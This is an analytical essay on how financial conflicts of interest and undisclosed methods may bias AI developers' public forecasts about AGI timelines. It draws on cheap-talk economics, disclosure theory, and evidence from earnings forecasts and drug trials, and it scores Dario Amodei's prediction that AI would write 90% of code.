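# Conflicts of interest and undisclosed methods in AI developers' public predictions

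## What AI developers predict and what a conflict of interest is

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They also make many of the most widely reported predictions about AI, such as when it will match human experts and how that will affect jobs and public safety. Their fundraising and lobbying depend on what investors and governments believe about AI's future, and they seldom publish how they reached a prediction. Readers can therefore fairly ask whether this interest distorts the predictions, and how outsiders could find out.

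A letter from Anthropic (2025), the company that develops the Claude models, illustrates the problem. In March 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting ideas for a national AI plan, and Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". By powerful AI it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every digital interface a human worker uses, work on complex tasks by themselves for days or weeks, and operate laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Elsewhere in the letter, the company was firmer, writing that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

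On its website, Anthropic summarized the letter in stronger words: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" and that it could also take much longer. He then set timing aside and wrote about what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

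Anthropic attached no probability to any of these versions. The letter gave "current research trajectories" as the basis for the date and cited, in a footnote, the essay that had put the question aside. In January 2026, Amodei (2026) again wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or possibly considerably further out. His brief explanation starts from scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. He wrote that the full subject "deserves an essay of its own".

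In the letter, Anthropic also asked for 50 additional gigawatts of electric power for the AI industry by 2027, a government-wide effort to put AI into federal employees' work, and tighter controls on the chips that Chinese competitors can buy. An official who expects powerful AI within two years has more reason to grant these requests than one who expects it in twenty. Some of what Anthropic supported could burden the company, though. It asked for stronger federal capacity to test AI models, and it accepted that developers should have to test for national security risks if evidence showed those risks to be critical.

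### Four kinds of prediction

The powerful AI forecast gives a date for a capability. Developers also predict effects on jobs and economic growth. Amodei, for example, said that AI would displace half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years (Fortune, 2026). Developers warn of catastrophe too. Amodei has written that powerful AI may be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, a warning discussed in a separate Fortune article (2026). They also describe how much of their own work AI already does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research staff use 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labor. That claim is about the present, but readers take it as evidence of what comes next, and OpenAI published it alongside a date for a fully automated AI researcher.

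Outsiders can check some of these predictions much more easily than others. Anyone can check a capability prediction once its date passes, provided people agree on what the capability was. Economists can look for displaced workers in labor statistics, though they have to separate AI's effect from the effects of interest rates and other influences on hiring. A decade without a catastrophe proves little about whether a warning was right, since the danger may have been small or the precautions may have worked. Only OpenAI can verify a count of the hours AI agents work inside the company.

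### Conflict of interest, bias, error and dishonesty

A conflict of interest exists when a speaker gains or loses depending on what the audience believes. An outsider can establish this from share ownership, fundraising plans and requests to government, without knowing what the speaker thinks. Every AI developer has a conflict of interest when it talks about the future of AI.

Forecasts are biased if they systematically miss in one direction, whether or not anyone intends it. A single forecast is not enough to show bias. If a company's predicted dates came too early nine times out of ten, its forecasts would be biased even if every employee had believed every date. An error is a single forecast that turned out wrong. Good forecasters make many errors, because events they give a 70% chance should fail to happen about three times in ten. Dishonesty means stating something one does not believe,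 so showing it requires evidence of what the speaker privately thought, such as internal documents or testimony.

People often confuse these four, usually by assuming that someone who profits from a claim must be lying about it. Two cases show why that doesn't follow.

A founder can sincerely believe a forecast that also benefits the company, and Amodei may well do so. He described the predictions in his 2024 essay as radical and said he meant them "earnestly and sincerely". He also said they could easily be wrong, and that his list of coming advances in biology did not rest on "any rigorous methodology". Even if we take him at his word and rule out dishonesty, he has a conflict of interest, because Anthropic benefits when investors believe in fast progress, whether or not he believes in it himself. His predictions could also be biased without his noticing. An explanation of his reasoning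 would therefore be more useful to readers than an assurance of his sincerity, because they could test the reasoning without judging his character.

A speaker with a financial stake in a prediction can still be right. Fortune's reporter judged that Amodei, who runs an AI company, had been "largely accurate" in predicting the arrival of certain AI capabilities, though less so about their effects. A financial stake is a reason to look for evidence beyond the speaker's word, but it does not affect whether the prediction is true. Being right a few times does not show that the speaker is unbiased, because someone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate in any period when progress is fast.

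A company's stated forecast can differ greatly from what most of its staff would say. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treats the date as Anthropic's official view, but its author knew of nobody at the company with timelines that short except Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark.

### Forecasts, targets and slogans

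A forecast states what someone believes will happen, while a target states what they are trying to achieve. A company can sensibly set a target it expects to miss, so a target alone is weak evidence of what the company believes will happen.

OpenAI's dates for automated research show how easily a target can be confused with a forecast. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced "internal goals" of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He described these as targets, adding "We may totally fail at this goal" in a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the same dates on a livestream but spoke of them as forecasts, saying the company "may be quite wrong about them". A reporter at The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction", while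 Redwood Research's author could not tell to what extent they were a prediction or an ambition.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached its goal of building a research intern. It explained that this meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the target, defined it and judged whether it had been met. Its judgment may have been fair, but an outsider would need the measurements to tell.

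Unlike weather forecasters, AI developers help to bring about what they predict. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organization RAND, compare this with Moore's Law. Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of progress in computer chips became a shared industry roadmap, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since any firm that didn't keep to that pace expected to fall behind. A developer's predicted date can likewise attract money and staff, which help the developer reach the predicted result sooner. If the date proves right, that may be due partly to insight and partly to the spending it attracted.

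A slogan cannot turn out to be true or false. The best-known one in this field is Anthropic's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Unlike most slogans, it has a definition with some substance, but people repeat the phrase without the definition, and nobody could name the day on which such a country came into existence.

### What a transparent forecast states

A forecaster has to state eight things so that outsiders can check the forecast and learn from it. The table compares these with what Anthropic published in March 2025.

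| Element | What the forecaster gives | Anthropic, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What will happen | A four-part definition of powerful AI |
| Resolution criteria | The written rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether it happened | None |
| Date | The deadline | "As soon as late 2026 or 2027" in the letter; "late 2026 or early 2027" on the website |
| Probability | How likely the event is by that date | None |
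| Data | The evidence used | "Current research trajectories"; the website adds Anthropic's own recent products |
| Reasoning | The steps from data to date | A reference to Amodei's essay, which does not derive a date |
| Past record | How earlier forecasts turned out | None |
| Interests | What the forecaster stands to gain or lose | The requests are in the letter, with no discussion of how the forecast bears on them |

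Redwood Research's author tried to fill some of the gaps from outside. He read the definition as implying that powerful AI could fully or almost fully automate AI research, the remote work in most scientific research organizations, and the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He proposed that the forecast has failed if AI systems are obviously incapable of all of these at the start of July 2027, which is seven months away as of December 2026. He also asked for predictions about earlier milestones, so that people on both sides could change their minds before the final date. He gave Anthropic some credit for being, as far as he knew, the only AI company with an official timeline for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that does most cognitive work as well as people.

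The missing probability was harder to infer. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, while "could emerge" might mean 25%. He thought the remark about the current administration implied perhaps 80% by January 2029. He settled on about 50% for early 2027, compared with his own estimate of 6%.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single event either happens or doesn't.

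The usual measure for individual forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that fails to happen scores 0.7² = 0.49, while someone who gives it 20% scores 0.2² = 0.04. If the event had happened, they would have scored 0.09 and 0.64. Saying 50% every time always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average over many questions is above 0.25 would have done better by saying 50% to each one.

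A speaker can expect her best score by announcing the probability she really believes, even if she has an interest in announcing a different one. If she believes an event has probability *q* but announces *p*, she should expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. She cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when she announces what she believes. If she believes 20% but says 70% because it sounds better to investors, she should expect 0.41 instead of the 0.16 she would expect from honesty. Exaggeration is penalized only if somebody records the number and scores it, so a speaker who says only that an event "could" happen avoids the penalty.

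If powerful AI does not arrive by the deadline, the formula gives a 50% forecast a score of 0.25, a 25% forecast about 0.06, and the 6% estimate less than 0.01. If it does arrive, the 6% estimate scores 0.88, which is very poor, and the 50% forecast still scores 0.25. Anthropic's wording is so vague that its score could be almost any of these, depending on which of its sentences one reads.

Even when a prediction includes a number, a single outcome would be weak evidence of its quality. Redwood Research's author acknowledges that a calibrated 50% forecast has a substantial chance of being wrong. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has a track record on AGI because no AGI forecast has yet resolved, and that skill on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. Scoring can still build a record on smaller questions, such as next year's benchmark results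 or the share of a company's code that AI writes.

### Who acts on the predictions

People act on these predictions long before anyone can check them. In November 2026, Amodei said in a video Anthropic made for investors before its stock market listing that AI could take four diseases off medicine's list of major unsolved challenges in less than ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable*. Students choose degrees by guessing which jobs will exist when they graduate. Governments ask the companies directly. Just Security lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among those who answered the 2025 White House request, and when the plan came out, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own response.

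None of these audiences can ignore the developers and ask someone neutral instead, because developers hold evidence that nobody else has. According to Sarma and colleagues, the most informative data on how far AI is speeding up AI research (internal productivity metrics, logs of code changes) belongs to the labs, and most of what outsiders know comes from lab researchers with incentives to emphasize AI's contribution. When OpenAI published its figures in September 2026, Fortune (2026) called them an "unusually granular picture" of automation inside a leading company, which suggests that the public normally sees much less. Investors also can't treat the companies' spending as independent evidence for their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms that invest the most are often the ones with the boldest timelines, so the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other.

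## How a financial interest can bend a forecast

Since the early 1980s, economists have modeled speakers who, like AI developers, know more than their audience and gain if the audience overestimates something. These models show how much the audience can still learn from such a speaker, and suggest what traces a financial interest would leave in a record of forecasts.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot verify it. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains when such messages are worthless. An employer learns nothing by asking applicants whether they are skilled, because every applicant wants the higher wage and will say yes. But two people who want exactly the same thing can tell each other the truth. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when interests overlap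 but don't match.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the simplest version of their model. The truth is a number *t*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the sender knows *t*. After hearing the sender's message, the receiver chooses an action *y* and loses (*y* − *t*)², so she wants her action to match the truth. The sender loses (*y* − *t* − *b*)², so he wants her action to exceed the truth by *b*. The receiver knows the size of this bias. Both want a higher action when the truth is higher, and they disagree only about how high it should be.

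Course slides from Duke University (2025) apply this to business, with *y* as the amount a company invests. Shareholders want investment to match the company's prospects, but the manager wants to invest more because he would like to run a larger company. For an AI developer, *t* could be how near AGI looks based on the developer's private evidence, with 1 meaning very near, and *y* could be how much investors commit.

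Honest reporting is not stable in this model. If the receiver took every report literally, a sender with a bias of 0.05 who saw that the truth was 0.30 would report 0.35 and get exactly the action he wanted. But the receiver knows his bias, so she would expect this and subtract 0.05, and he would then add more to his report.

The sender can still convey rough categories. Suppose he says "low" when the truth is below some border *x* and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low" the receiver picks the middle of the low category, *x*/2, and on hearing "high" she picks (1 + *x*)/2. The arrangement holds only if a sender standing exactly at the border does not care which word he uses. His preferred action, *x* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between her two actions:

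*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.05, the border is at 0.40, so the low category is shorter than the high one. If they were equally long, a sender just below the border would say "high", because he prefers the higher action. Widening the high category puts the receiver's response to "high" so far above the border that even the sender doesn't want it when the truth is below the border.

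With more categories, the same reasoning applies at every border, so each category is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the shortest has length *d*, then *k* categories fill the range when *kd* + 2*bk*(*k* − 1) = 1. Since *d* must be positive, *k* categories are possible only if *b* is less than 1/[2*k*(*k* − 1)]. That limit is about 0.083 for three categories and 0.042 for four, so a bias of 0.05 allows three at most. With three categories, the lengths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, and the borders are at 0.133 and 0.467. A receiver who hears the top message chooses 0.733, although the truth could be anywhere from 0.467 to 1.

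When the bias reaches 0.25, the border between "low" and "high" falls to zero and the low category disappears. At this bias or any higher one, the sender can convey nothing, and the receiver does best to ignore him and choose 0.5. The table shows the most informative arrangement at several levels of bias, with the receiver's average squared error.

| Bias *b* | Categories | Borders | Receiver's average squared error |
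|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | None needed | 0 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

A small bias therefore leaves most of the information intact. With a bias of 0.05, the receiver's error is about a fifth of what it would be if she heard nothing.

### What "AGI is close" conveys

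If a developer's statement that AGI is close were cheap talk of this kind, it would belong to the top category, which is the widest, so a developer with strong evidence and one with middling evidence would say the same thing. Even if they named a year, both would name the same one, and listeners would learn only "fairly soon". The lowest category is the narrowest, so a developer who said AGI was far off would tell investors much more.

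The receiver in this model allows for the sender's bias, so her action is right on average. The sender doesn't get the inflated action he wanted, and the lost precision hurts him too. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of lecture slides on the model, shows that the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's remaining uncertainty plus *b*², so for a given bias he always prefers her to be less uncertain. A developer with good evidence would gain from a way to prove it.

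AI developers and their audiences differ from those in the model. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the developer's only advantage is having seen more evidence. The audience also has to guess how large the developer's bias is. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002), a study of companies' earnings forecasts, cites a theoretical result that investors who are unsure of a manager's incentives cannot tell how much bias to subtract, so they respond less to everything the manager reports. The public therefore gives even an honest developer's forecasts less weight when it is unsure of the developer's motives.

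Real listeners may also be too trusting. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) had people play a game of this kind in a laboratory. The senders' messages were more informative than the theory allows, and the receivers also relied on them more than it allows. So people seem to be both more honest and easier to mislead than the model assumes.

Reputation is the main reason to expect more honesty outside the laboratory. *Managers' Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings*, a study of whether such forecasts are cheap talk, lists personal credibility and a loyal base of investors among managers' reasons to tell the truth. But reputation works only under certain conditions. In earlier theoretical work, Stocken showed that a manager who talks to investors repeatedly will almost always report truthfully if he is patient, investors judge him over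 a long enough period, and later earnings reports are good enough to check his claims against. A developer's predicted date for AGI does not meet the last condition, because the developer will have raised and spent the money before anyone can check the prediction.

### When silence about a method is bad news

Cheap talk includes no evidence that listeners can verify. A developer could provide such evidence by publishing its data, the calculation behind its predicted date and the results of applying the same method to past years. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately concluded that if a speaker can withhold such evidence but cannot falsify it, listeners should assume the worst about whatever the speaker withholds.

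Suppose forecasting methods come in five equally common grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and every developer wants the public to rate its method as highly as possible. If all of them stayed silent, the public would assume the average grade of 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing. The remaining silent developers would then average 2, so those with a 3 would publish. That would lower the average to 1.5, so those with a 2 would publish too. Only developers with a 1 would stay silent, and the public would be right to assume that any silent developer has a 1.

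Restaurant hygiene grades show where the argument can fail. According to an article on VoxEU, a restaurant with an A should display it, and then one with a B should too, so customers don't assume it got a C. In practice, voluntary disclosure is common but far from complete. The theory holds only if businesses cannot lie, disclosure costs little, and customers understand why a business might stay silent.

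Customers often fail to treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which a sender saw a number and could reveal or withhold it, but not misstate it. A receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more when the guess was high, and the receiver earned more when it was accurate. Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. They earned more by doing this because many receivers were not skeptical enough when a number was withheld, and senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average. Receivers became more skeptical with repeated feedback, which people who follow AGI forecasts have not had.

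Trade secrets weaken the argument even when the audience is sophisticated. A developer's best evidence about future progress includes how its unreleased models improve with more computing power, which competitors would also like to see. Suppose that in the five-grade example, publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 1.2 grades. Developers with a 4 or a 5 still publish, but a developer with a 3 does not, because it would gain only one grade over the silent group's average of 2. Developers with average methods now stay silent along with those with poor ones, so the public can no longer infer that a silent developer's methods are the worst.

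A developer will keep even the best method secret if disclosing it would be damaging enough. Its silence is therefore most suspicious when it withholds something easy and harmless to publish, such as a probability, a resolution rule or a list of its past forecasts. None of these would tell a competitor how to train a model.

A developer could also choose a date first and then construct a calculation to publish in support of it. Outsiders could check the arithmetic but not whether the forecast came from that calculation. A seller also chooses which verifiable information to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with a company selling shares that gives investors an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of its technology. Each of these can be genuine while the seller withholds something more important.

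### Believers found the companies

AI developers' forecasts can lean toward fast progress even if nobody exaggerates or hides anything, because people who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to start, join or stay at an AI company.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose qualified researchers' honest estimates of the time until AGI are spread evenly from 5 to 45 years, and the right answer is 25, so the researchers are right on average. Now suppose that only those who expect AGI within 15 years join developers. The developers' staff will expect it in 10 years on average, which is 15 years too soon, even though every one of them is sincere. If the right answer were 10 years, the same selection would produce a staff that was right on average.

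Selection probably continues inside the companies. An employee who loses faith in fast progress has a reason to leave, and a founder with a bolder forecast may raise money more easily. But the apparent gap between Anthropic's official date and its staff's views suggests that selection does not make everyone agree.

The reason a developer's forecasts are early matters for remedies as well as for blame. If executives are exaggerating to investors, removing the financial stake or punishing exaggeration should lead to later predicted dates. Neither would help if the people running the company sincerely believe the forecasts, since they would go on believing them. Readers would then do better to compare developers' forecasts with those of people outside the industry.

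Outsiders are self-selected too. An academic who has argued for years that current methods will fail has a reputation at stake, even if no money is involved. People may also have joined AI developers because they saw good evidence sooner than others. Selection explains why insiders and outsiders differ, but it doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

### Different audiences, different incentives

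So far we have assumed that a developer has one audience and always wants to push that audience's beliefs upward. Real developers speak to several audiences at once, and can gain from either a bold or a modest forecast with each of them.

| Audience | How a developer gains if they expect fast or drastic change | How it gains if they expect slow or mild change |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | A higher valuation and more money for computing power | Fewer disappointed shareholders and lawsuits |
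| Customers | They adopt AI early so as not to fall behind | They buy this year's product instead of waiting for a better one |
| Recruits | Urgent work, and shares that could become very valuable | Less worry about helping to build something dangerous |
| Regulators | Support for power plants, chip controls and government purchases | Less reason to restrict the developer |
| Workers | They learn to use the products | Less resistance to AI in the workplace |

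A skeptic can find a motive for almost any forecast. The skeptic might say that a developer predicting AGI within two years wants investment, or that one predicting it in twenty years wants regulators to relax. Warning of catastrophe can make the product look powerful or help the developer obtain rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, while reassurance can keep customers calm. Each of these explanations may be correct in a given case. But a skeptic could say "the company gains from it" about any of these forecasts, so that claim by itself is not evidence of bias.

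Incentives can help show whether a forecast is biased when someone states in advance which incentive should dominate and which way it should push the forecast. In a pitch to investors, for instance, a developer's reasons to promise fast progress should usually outweigh its fear of disappointing them later. In testimony about a proposed restriction, a developer that opposes the restriction can be expected to play down the danger. If a developer's forecasts changed with its audience as predicted, the pattern would be hard to explain as honest error.

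Conflicting incentives can make a public statement more credible. Wolitzky notes that a sender who wants to raise one listener's estimate and lower another's may tell the truth when both are listening, although he would mislead each of them in private. A forecast that investors and regulators hear together may therefore deserve somewhat more trust than one made in a private pitch. But speaking publicly can also make a forecast less informative. A developer that shares one audience's interests but has a strong incentive to mislead another could inform the first in private, yet may be unable to inform either when both are listening.

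### Four tests for bias

One test for bias is whether a forecaster's errors fall mostly on one side. An unbiased forecaster should be too early about as often as too late. If her errors are independent, the chance that at least nine out of ten are too early is about 1%. But independent errors are hard to get in AI. If ten employees predict AGI by 2027, they will all be right or all be wrong, so their forecasts count for little more than one. One-sided errors also don't show whether the forecasters were sincere.

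Another approach is to compare developers with people who know nearly as much but have less at stake. If developers expect much faster progress, the reason may be their interests, selection or better information. Only outcomes can show which group was closer. The comparison group also needs to be chosen carefully. Della Vigna and Gentzkow's research review *Persuasion* warns that certifiers, media firms and financial analysts, who might seem more objective, have complex incentives of their own.

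A third test is whether what one speaker says changes over time as their incentives do. Selection can't easily explain such a change, because the speaker's temperament stays the same. Suppose a chief executive predicted earlier dates for AGI before each round of fundraising and later dates afterward. An observer would suspect the fundraising, but would first have to rule out new evidence, since companies often raise money just after a technical success. If independent forecasters moved their dates at the same time and by a similar amount, the evidence probably changed.

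The last test is whether a company's forecast changes when the law punishes false statements. Economists call speech "cheap talk" when it carries no direct penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, analyzes speech that does carry a penalty, which falls between cheap talk and evidence that nobody can falsify. If a company makes a bold forecast in an interview and a weaker one where its officers could be sued, it may not fully believe the bold one. But lawyers add warnings to legal documents regardless of what executives believe, so the cautious version could be the distorted one.

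Liability seems to affect company forecasts. Rogers and Stocken report that research from 1995 found no bias in the forecasts of companies that were raising money, when the threat of a lawsuit is severe. This is surprising, since companies should be most tempted to exaggerate when they need money.

### Earnings forecasts

A company's forecast of its own earnings is the closest parallel to a developer's prediction. Rogers and Stocken collected 955 forecasts that 600 publicly traded companies made between 1996 and 2000. For each company and fiscal year, they took the first forecast of annual earnings per share, which came an average of 191 days before the year ended. They measured the error as the forecast minus the reported figure, divided by the share price.

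They also named two opposing incentives before looking at the errors, which kept them from finding a motive for every error afterward. Managers of companies in financial distress have reason to be optimistic, because good prospects may persuade shareholders not to replace them. In industries that a few companies dominate, managers have reason to be pessimistic, because poor prospects may discourage new competitors.

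Neither incentive should have much effect where investors can easily catch a biased forecast. Rogers and Stocken therefore estimated how hard each company's earnings were to predict, using signs such as disagreement among stock analysts and the spread of the analysts' past errors. Where prediction was hard, distressed companies issued more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones (t = 8.98), and companies in concentrated industries issued more pessimistic forecasts than others (t = −3.30). Researchers usually treat a t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction as unlikely to be chance. The full model, which included several other company traits, accounted for about 27% of the variation in forecast errors.

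Most of the bias was upward. The model predicted that 711 of the forecasts would be optimistic and 244 pessimistic. Forecasts above analysts' expectations were too high by an average of 1.5% of the share price. Forecasts below expectations were also too high, by 1.8%, so managers who delivered bad news tended to understate it.

Investors discounted good news roughly in line with its predictable bias, but at first they took bad news at face value. Over the following 30 trading days, share prices moved as if investors had noticed the mistake. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Stocken suggested that investors assume a manager who gives bad news is probably being truthful. People who hear a warning from an AI developer may make the same assumption, and these results are a reason to check it.

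The study also suggests that track records may be less useful than hoped, because a company's previous error did not reliably predict its next one. That may be partly because more than a third of the forecasts had no earlier one to compare with, and Rogers and Stocken had to enter a zero for those. In the version they published in 2005, they added lawsuits and managers' own share trading to the incentives they examined, and again found that managers bend forecasts more when the market is less able to detect it.

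### Stock analysts and drug studies

Stock analysts offer a cleaner comparison between people with more and less at stake. In a 1999 study, Roni Michaely and Kent Womack looked at companies that had recently gone public. The investment bank that underwrites such an offering organizes it and earns fees from it, and the bank's own analysts may then recommend the stock. Soon after the offering, analysts at the lead underwriter issued about 50% more buy recommendations than analysts at other firms.

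The stocks that the underwriter's analysts recommended did worse than those that unaffiliated analysts recommended, both before and after the recommendation. This suggests that bias contributed to that gap, because if the underwriter's analysts had simply known the company better, the stocks they recommended should have done better. Michaely and Womack concluded that investors did not recognize the full extent of the bias.

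Medicine has the largest body of evidence. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues gathered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Studies funded by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report favorable results on the product's effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. The design flaws that reviewers usually check for did not explain the difference.

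A company can get such a result without falsifying data, by comparing its drug with a weak competing treatment or by measuring the outcome on which its drug does best. AI developers make similar choices when they decide which benchmarks to report and which trend to extrapolate.

### How far the comparison reaches

Like the managers and sponsors in these studies, AI developers know more than their audience and gain from what it believes. Their AGI forecasts are much harder to check than earnings forecasts, and Rogers and Stocken found that incentives biased forecasts most where checking was hard. Forecasts made further ahead were also more optimistic, even though all of them covered a single fiscal year, and AGI forecasts often look several years ahead. Rogers and Stocken left out qualitative statements such as "we are bullish about earnings this year" because investors can't easily compare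 them with results, and much of what developers say about AGI is no more specific.

These methods are harder to apply to AI developers' predictions. An earnings forecast can be compared with a figure that an independent auditor has examined, although earlier research cited by Rogers and Stocken found signs that managers adjust reported earnings to fit their earlier forecasts. AI developers have more freedom to make the result fit the forecast, because they often define the milestone and judge whether they have reached it, as OpenAI did with its "research intern" milestone.

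The sample is also much smaller for AI. Rogers and Stocken could pool forecasts from hundreds of companies that report earnings every year, and most of the companies contributed only one. Only a handful of developers train the most capable models, and AGI will arrive at most once. Drug researchers can compare a manufacturer's trial with someone else's trial of the same product, but nobody outside a developer can repeat a forecast that depends on its internal data.

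Nobody can measure the bias in AGI forecasts by borrowing a percentage from finance or medicine. But those industries do show that experts' forecasts and findings can favor their own interests even when they expect to be checked. To learn whether the same is true of AI developers, researchers have to start with predictions whose dates have passed.

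## How AI companies' dated forecasts turned out

Few of the developers' best-known predictions have reached their dates, and those that have came without a probability or resolution criteria. Anyone scoring them therefore has to decide what the forecast covers, estimate how confident the speaker was and choose a measurement. These choices have to come before checking the outcome, because someone who looks at the outcome first can pick whichever reading makes the speaker right or wrong.

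### Scoring the 90% forecast

On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the world was not far from AI writing 90% of the code: "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He said programmers would still decide what the software should do and make the main design decisions.

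Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research author who put 6% on powerful AI by early 2027, scored this forecast about seven months later in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

Greenblatt first had to decide whose code the forecast covered, because Amodei didn't say. Amodei could have meant everyone's code, professional software engineers' code, or Anthropic's. Greenblatt chose Anthropic's and called this the charitable reading. He thought the forecast looked substantially worse if it covered all professional software engineering.

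To turn Amodei's range of dates into a probability, Greenblatt assumed that Amodei saw a 50% chance of the event happening by the middle of the range, 4.5 months. He then added some chance for the remaining six weeks, for a total of about 65% by six months. Amodei's sentence about twelve months is a much weaker commitment because he only said "may".

Greenblatt counted lines of code that Anthropic merged, meaning lines the company accepted into a codebase that other employees might use or that it might deploy. He left out training data that AI generates for other AI, and probably also scripts that somebody runs once and throws away. He included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was the kind of thing employees sometimes write, and this choice helps Amodei.

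Greenblatt estimated that in October 2025, AI wrote about 50% of the merged lines across Anthropic and around 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one counts all code that was useful to anyone, including throwaway scripts. He relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't fully check his figures either.

On the measure he had chosen, the forecast failed. He expressed the cost in bits, which come from a scoring rule that looks at the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Each time that probability halves, the forecaster loses one bit. On Greenblatt's reading, Amodei gave 35% to missing the six-month deadline. Someone who gave 70% to missing it would be exactly one bit ahead:

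log₂(0.70 / 0.35) = 1

Someone who gave an 80% chance that the event wouldn't happen would be 1.2 bits ahead, and someone certain that it wouldn't happen would be only 1.5 bits ahead. Greenblatt guessed that he would have won a little over one bit. He had predicted that the event wouldn't happen but never wrote down a full set of probabilities, so his side of the comparison is a reconstruction too.

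One bit is weak evidence. An observer who initially trusted Amodei's and Greenblatt's views equally should now favor Greenblatt's by two to one. Amodei's 65% forecast has a Brier score of 0.42.

### "Absolutely true"

In September 2025, as the six months in his forecast ran out, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The next month, at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he recalled the forecast, noted that some people thought it was wrong, and said that within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with, "that is absolutely true". When Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was so "on many teams" but not uniformly.

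MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* changed the qualification "many teams" to "most teams" in its text and left it out of its headline. An Anthropic employee also made the 90% claim at a conference called The Curve, and Greenblatt came to think this was simply false.

Redwood Research put little of the blame on journalists, since Amodei could easily have corrected the record. Greenblatt also thought that a careful listener who heard the whole exchange could have formed a nearly correct picture. He worried more about Amodei's reluctance to admit that the forecast had been wrong than about its boldness, because Anthropic's plans for handling dangerous AI depend on people trusting what it says about its models. He advised discounting Amodei's offhand remarks, particularly where Amodei has an incentive to mislead, and relying on the precise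 figures in system cards, the technical documents that developers publish with new models.

It would be hard to prove dishonesty from this. Amodei may have had only a vague idea of the number, as Greenblatt suspected about the September remark, but his vagueness favored the company.

### When Anthropic passed 90%

In January 2026, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* reported that the prediction had become "an operational reality". Five months later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI's role in its own development, gave a lower figure for Claude's share of the company's merged code, more than 80% as of May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

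According to a footnote, the two numbers differ because Anthropic's leaders included scripts and experimental code when they said 90% or more, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production. Greenblatt had drawn the same distinction the previous autumn. Anthropic added that the 80% is conservative because its system fails to credit some of Claude's lines and other software automatically generated some of the remaining code.

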